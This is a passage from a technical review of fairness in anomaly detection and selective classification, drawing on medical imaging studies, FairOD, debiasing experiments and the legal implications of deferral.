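Meissen and colleagues found that a group's subgroup AUROC rose almost linearly with its share of the training set, and they call these relations "fairness laws". The correlation averaged 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. A developer could predict a group's result for any mixture by training one detector without that group and another on only that group, then drawing a line between the two results. Such predictions were off by only 0.005 to 0.006 on average.

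A group's share affected its figure more for some groups than for others. Going from no women to only women raised the women's figure by about 0.089, while the equivalent change for men raised theirs by 0.050. The increase was 0.074 for young people and 0.040 for old people.

Training on equal numbers of images from men and women did not close the gap between them. The figure was higher for men in all three collections, and in the Bethesda collection it was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. It was higher for old people than for young people in two collections, but in the Boston collection it was 0.73 for the young and 0.63 for the old. Race was the only attribute for which balanced training left no significant difference.

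The sexes came closest to parity with 70% women in the Stanford training set, 80% in Boston and 100% in Bethesda. The Bethesda result follows from the slopes, since moving from half women to all women raises the women's figure by about 0.045 and lowers the men's by 0.025, which still leaves about 0.04 of the original gap of 0.11. More than a third of the improvement in parity comes from making the detector worse for men, because the training set had a fixed size and every added woman replaced a man. A hospital that adds women's images without discarding any men's might avoid the decline for men, but the experiment did not test this.

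Age and sex gaps also compounded each other. Meissen and colleagues trained a detector on the Boston hospital's own mix of patients and found that men led women by 0.042 among the young and by 0.085 among the old. The young led the old by 0.068 among men and 0.112 among women. Old women scored about 0.15 below young men, whereas the difference would have been 0.11 if age and sex had acted separately.

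Part of the age gap could come from faulty labels. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and Meissen and colleagues note that the software's errors are especially common for the oldest patients. If the software labels a diseased X-ray as healthy, a detector's correct flag is counted as a false alarm.

Meissen and colleagues also calculated an ordinary AUROC within each group of the Bethesda collection, and it did not improve as the group's share grew. They treat this as a defect of ordinary AUROC. The result also suggests that the extra images lowered the scores of a group's healthy and diseased X-rays together without making them easier to tell apart. A separate threshold for each group could have a similar effect without new images, but they object that records often lack the patient's group and that combined groups are small.

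### Brain scans

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained several detectors on about 3,000 MRI scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89. The detectors flag individual voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. On 725 scans of healthy adults from a study of ageing, every detector raised more false alarms with age, and more for men than for women. This sex gap is the reverse of the one in chest X-rays, so a developer can't assume that the same sex will be at a disadvantage in every kind of image.

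The most accurate detectors were among those with the smallest gaps, perhaps because a detector that recognises lesions well is less prone to errors caused by normal ageing.

Frotscher and colleagues then cut the training set to 3% of its size, or 92 scans. Most detectors found lesions about as well as before and raised about as many false alarms. The researchers conclude that the algorithms limit performance more than the amount of data does. More than half of the full training set came from collections of children and young adults, but the experiment did not compare different age mixes, so it does not rule out an effect of age mix. The chest X-ray results suggest that the mix can matter even when the total number of images does not.

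### How FairOD evens out the flags

Instead of changing the data, a developer can change what the detector learns. *FairOD* describes an autoencoder that minimises

L = α L_rec + (1 − α) L_group + γ L_rank

where α and γ set the weight of each term. L_rec is the usual reconstruction error. L_group is the absolute correlation between people's scores and their group membership, which pushes the groups towards equal flag rates.

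Zero correlation does not guarantee equal flag rates, as *FairOD* acknowledges. With two groups, zero correlation requires only that their average scores match. If both groups' scores average 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, a threshold that flags 5% of the first group flags 14% of the second.

A detector could also equalise flag rates by flagging people in the smaller group at random. L_rank discourages this by comparing the new ranking within each group with the ranking from an ordinary autoencoder. If person i had an ordinary score of bᵢ and now ranks in place rᵢ within the group, the group's total is

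DCG = Σᵢ (2^bᵢ − 1) / log₂(1 + rᵢ)

L_rank is the sum over the groups of 1 minus the ratio of this total to its highest possible value. Suppose three people had ordinary scores of 3, 2 and 1. Keeping them in that order gives the highest total, 9.39, and no penalty. Swapping the first two gives a total of 7.92 and a penalty of 0.16, while swapping the last two gives a penalty of only 0.03. The top of the ranking matters most because the detector will flag the people there.

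Training requires each person's group membership but no examples of known outliers. The finished detector does not need group membership, which matters where the law forbids using race or sex in a decision.

*FairOD* reports tests on six data sets, each with four majority members for every minority member and 5% outliers. They included credit records, with customers aged 25 or under as the minority, and tweets, with African-American dialect as the minority and abusive posts as the outliers. On average, the detector flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates, and its measure of equality was nine times the ordinary autoencoder's. This was partly because the loss and the choice of settings both aimed at equal rates. The comparison with the true labels is better evidence, because the detector never used them. By that comparison, detection accuracy was also similar for the two groups, and overall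 AUROC was about as high as the ordinary autoencoder's.

In the later simulations by Ding and colleagues, FairOD coped well when a group only shrank, but not with misreported group membership or with noisy records and scattered outliers. L_rank may be part of the reason, because it preserves the ordinary autoencoder's ranking within each group, including any errors caused by bad records.

### Equal flag rates and equal precision

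Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, with 100 outliers in group A and 20 in group B. An investigator can examine 120 people and has a perfect detector.

| Rule | Flags in A (correct) | Flags in B (correct) | Precision in A | Precision in B | Outliers missed in A | Outliers missed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every outlier | 100 (100) | 20 (20) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Equal flag rates | 60 (60) | 60 (20) | 100% | 33% | 40 | 0 |
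| Equal flag rates and equal precision | 60 (20) | 60 (20) | 33% | 33% | 80 | 0 |

Equal flag rates force the investigator to examine 40 innocent people in group B while ignoring 40 outliers in group A. Precision can then be equal only if the detector deliberately does badly in group A. The general relation is

precision = detection rate × outlier rate / flag rate

Outliers are one-fifth as common in group B as in group A, so a detector with equal flag rates and equal precision in both groups must have a detection rate five times as high in group B. A detector with the same non-zero detection rate in each group therefore cannot have both equal flag rates and equal precision.

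The case for equal flag rates is strongest when nobody knows each group's true outlier rate, as when past arrests are the only evidence. Equal flag rates spread the burden of investigation across groups without relying on disputed labels. *FairOD* also appeals to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not suffer for circumstances they did not choose, such as their race. The weakness of equal flag rates is that a detector can achieve them by flagging people at random.

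The argument for equal precision is that a flag should be equally likely to be correct whichever group the flagged person belongs to. Under the second rule, an investigator who treats all flags alike will wrongly suspect two of every three people flagged in group B. But checking precision requires reliable findings about the flagged people, and precision doesn't account for the outliers the detector missed.

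Neither criterion directly measures the false-alarm rate, which is the risk that an innocent person is flagged. Meissen and colleagues compared this rate because needless tests and treatment can harm healthy patients. The false-alarm rate is usually the most relevant figure when a flag leads to scrutiny. If a flag leads to care, the miss rate can matter more, because a patient whose disease is missed is not examined further.

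The choice also affects later systems if investigators' findings become training data. *FairOD* proves that when a detector beats random selection and flags every group at the same rate, outliers must be more common among the flagged members of at least one group than in that group as a whole. A developer who estimates a group's crime rate from its flagged members will therefore often overestimate it, even if every investigation is correct.

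### Debiased classifiers

Developers also try to make the classifier fairer, which can weaken a detector that depends on it. Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, tested seven debiasing methods on two text classifiers. One classified tweets as happy or sad, and the groups were tweets in Standard American English and tweets in African American English. The other identified people's professions from their biographies, and the groups were women and men. For each class, the methods aimed to make the classifier equally likely to recognise it in both groups.

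The table gives the change in AUROC, in percentage points, for detecting text from other data sets with five of the methods. DDU is a score based on the density of the classifier's features.

| Debiasing method | Tweets, softmax | Tweets, DDU | Biographies, softmax | Biographies, DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the examples (BTJ) | −8.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Resampling the examples (BTEO) | −7.3 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
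| Training against a network that guesses the group (Adv) | −6.2 | −3.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Evening out the groups' losses (GDdiff) | −2.6 | −10.1 | −4.3 | −0.3 |
| Removing group information from the features (INLP) | −16.8 | +0.1 | −2.7 | 0 |

All seven debiasing methods made detection with softmax worse on the tweets, but several barely affected detection with DDU. Combining DDU with reweighting or resampling made the classifier fairer without worsening detection on either data set. A developer who debiases a classifier should therefore test the detector again, and may need to switch to a different detection score.

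Kuzmin and colleagues also measured how well uncertainty identified the classifier's mistakes. On biographies, resampling lowered accuracy by only 0.9%, but the error measure for deferral, averaged over different numbers of deferred cases, rose by more than 25%. This test set had the same links between gender and profession as the training set, so a classifier that relied on stereotypes had an advantage. When the test set had equal numbers of women and men in each profession, resampling no longer noticeably hurt performance. On balanced tweets, debiasing improved both accuracy and deferral.

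The detection AUROCs pool all the writers, so they cannot reveal whether debiasing changed the false-alarm rate on tweets in African American English.

### When deferral widens the gap

A flag usually leads to deferral. Experiments since 2020 have found that deferral can widen the accuracy gap between groups, even though it should remove bad predictions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and notes that deferral may even lower accuracy for the group that already had the worst predictions. An invented example with 1,000 patients shows how this can happen.

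| | Majority | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 |
| Correct with no deferral | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| Deferred because of low confidence | 200 (22%) | 50 (50%) |
| Correct among the predictions kept | 680 of 700 (97%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Deferral raises overall accuracy on the predictions kept from 87% to 94%, but lowers it from 60% to 50% in the small group. Accuracy falls there because the model is often confident for the wrong reason, as when it classifies a landbird by the water behind it. Patients in that group also wait more often, because more of their cases are deferred.

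The small group can still benefit from the system as a whole. The model would have been right about 35 of the group's 50 deferred patients. If doctors are right about 43 of them, the group's correct diagnoses rise from 60 to 68. A hospital therefore needs to measure the accuracy of the final decisions for each group, including the doctors' decisions, as well as the accuracy of the predictions that the model kept.

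Kuzmin and colleagues simulated such a system by replacing every deferred prediction with the correct answer. The gap between groups shrank as deferrals increased, as it must eventually when the reviewer never errs. But on biographies, one debiased classifier that was fairer than the ordinary one before deferral became less fair than it once the system deferred more than about 15% of cases.

Deferral works better when the classifier starts out about equally accurate for every group. In the early experiments, deferral then improved accuracy for all of them. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* proves that deferring on the least confident cases improves performance for each group if a given confidence means the same chance of being right in every group, a condition called sufficiency. The example breaks this condition because high confidence means 97% accuracy in one group and 50%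 in the other. The skin-tone recalibration study aimed for a similar agreement between confidence and accuracy.

Another approach is to defer when a prediction looks either unfair or uncertain. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) compares this with deferring on uncertainty alone in income prediction. With uncertainty alone, the share of high earners wrongly classed as low earners differed by 0.4 between white men and Black women. Adding the fairness check reduced the range across groups to 0.2, but overall performance improved slightly less.

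*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based deferral burdens small subgroups because the model has too little data on them to make confident predictions. Its alternative determines a small subgroup's prediction using the broader groups its members belong to, and defers only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This avoids many deferrals for small groups, but it could also give them the majority's answer when they differ from the majority, without the human review that might have caught the mistake.

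### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

Sargeant and colleagues examine how deferral affects people applying for credit or awaiting a criminal sentence. Their model measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two outcomes runs from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when it gives each outcome a 50% chance. A threshold of 0.9 would defer every case with a predicted probability between about 32% and 68%. If lenders have little data on a group, more of its members fall in that range. They wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer reads the file.

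Under the UK's Equality Act, a neutral rule can be unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a deferral threshold could fail this test because less harmful alternatives exist, including recalibration, separate thresholds for different groups, and showing the prediction with a warning instead of withholding it. Separate thresholds are also legally risky, because a threshold that openly depends on race could count as direct discrimination, for which the law allows almost no defence.

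Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning on legal grounds, because everyone then goes through the same process, but they are unsure that it improves decisions. They cite evidence that when people overrule a model's predictions, most do no better than chance or favour already advantaged groups. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a reoffending score if it came with written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges sceptical, because few judges can evaluate the tool and the score influences them anyway.

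The evidence on overruling counts at least as much against showing a prediction with a warning as against deferral, because people can overrule only a prediction they have seen, and deferral makes them decide without one. The two case studies are hypothetical, so they do not measure how often either design harms a group.

Whether to show the model's prediction for an unfamiliar input depends on why the input looks unfamiliar. The prediction may still help a dermatologist with a rare in-distribution melanoma, but withholding it is safer for a new class such as psoriasis. Since the detector often can't distinguish these cases, a clinic could ask the dermatologist to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, so that the prediction is available but doesn't influence the first judgement.

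Deferral can also hide deliberate discrimination. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions about people it would rather not serve. A lender could slow down applications from one district and blame the model. To detect this, an auditor would need each group's deferral rates, waiting times and final decisions.

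### What each remedy needs

The remedies make different demands, and a clinic may be unable to meet some of them.

| Remedy | Group labels | Other requirements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the training mix | for training | more examples from some groups | gaps between the sexes remained at equal shares |
| Separate thresholds | for calibration and every new input | at least 19 calibration examples per group at a 5% target | more misses where the threshold rises |
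| FairOD | for training | a detector that the developer can retrain | lower precision where outliers are rare |
| Recalibrating confidence by atypicality | none | a labelled calibration set | does not make a rare input look less strange |
| Human review | none, except for audits | reviewers who are more accurate than the model on deferred cases | delays, and reviewers' own biases |

A developer can narrow the choice of fix by comparing each group's ordinary AUROC with its false-alarm rate. If a group has many false alarms but a normal AUROC, its scores are probably too high overall, and a separate threshold or a different training mix may be enough. If its AUROC is also low, moving the threshold only exchanges false alarms for misses, so the detector needs better features or a different score.

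Both comparisons need group labels, and the recorded groups may not be the ones with the largest gaps. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that algorithms found subgroups of medical images with much larger performance gaps than the usual demographic groups. The work concerns diagnostic models, but a developer could search a detector's false alarms in the same way. A search for large gaps tends to find some by chance, so the developer should confirm them on new patients before collecting data or changing thresholds.
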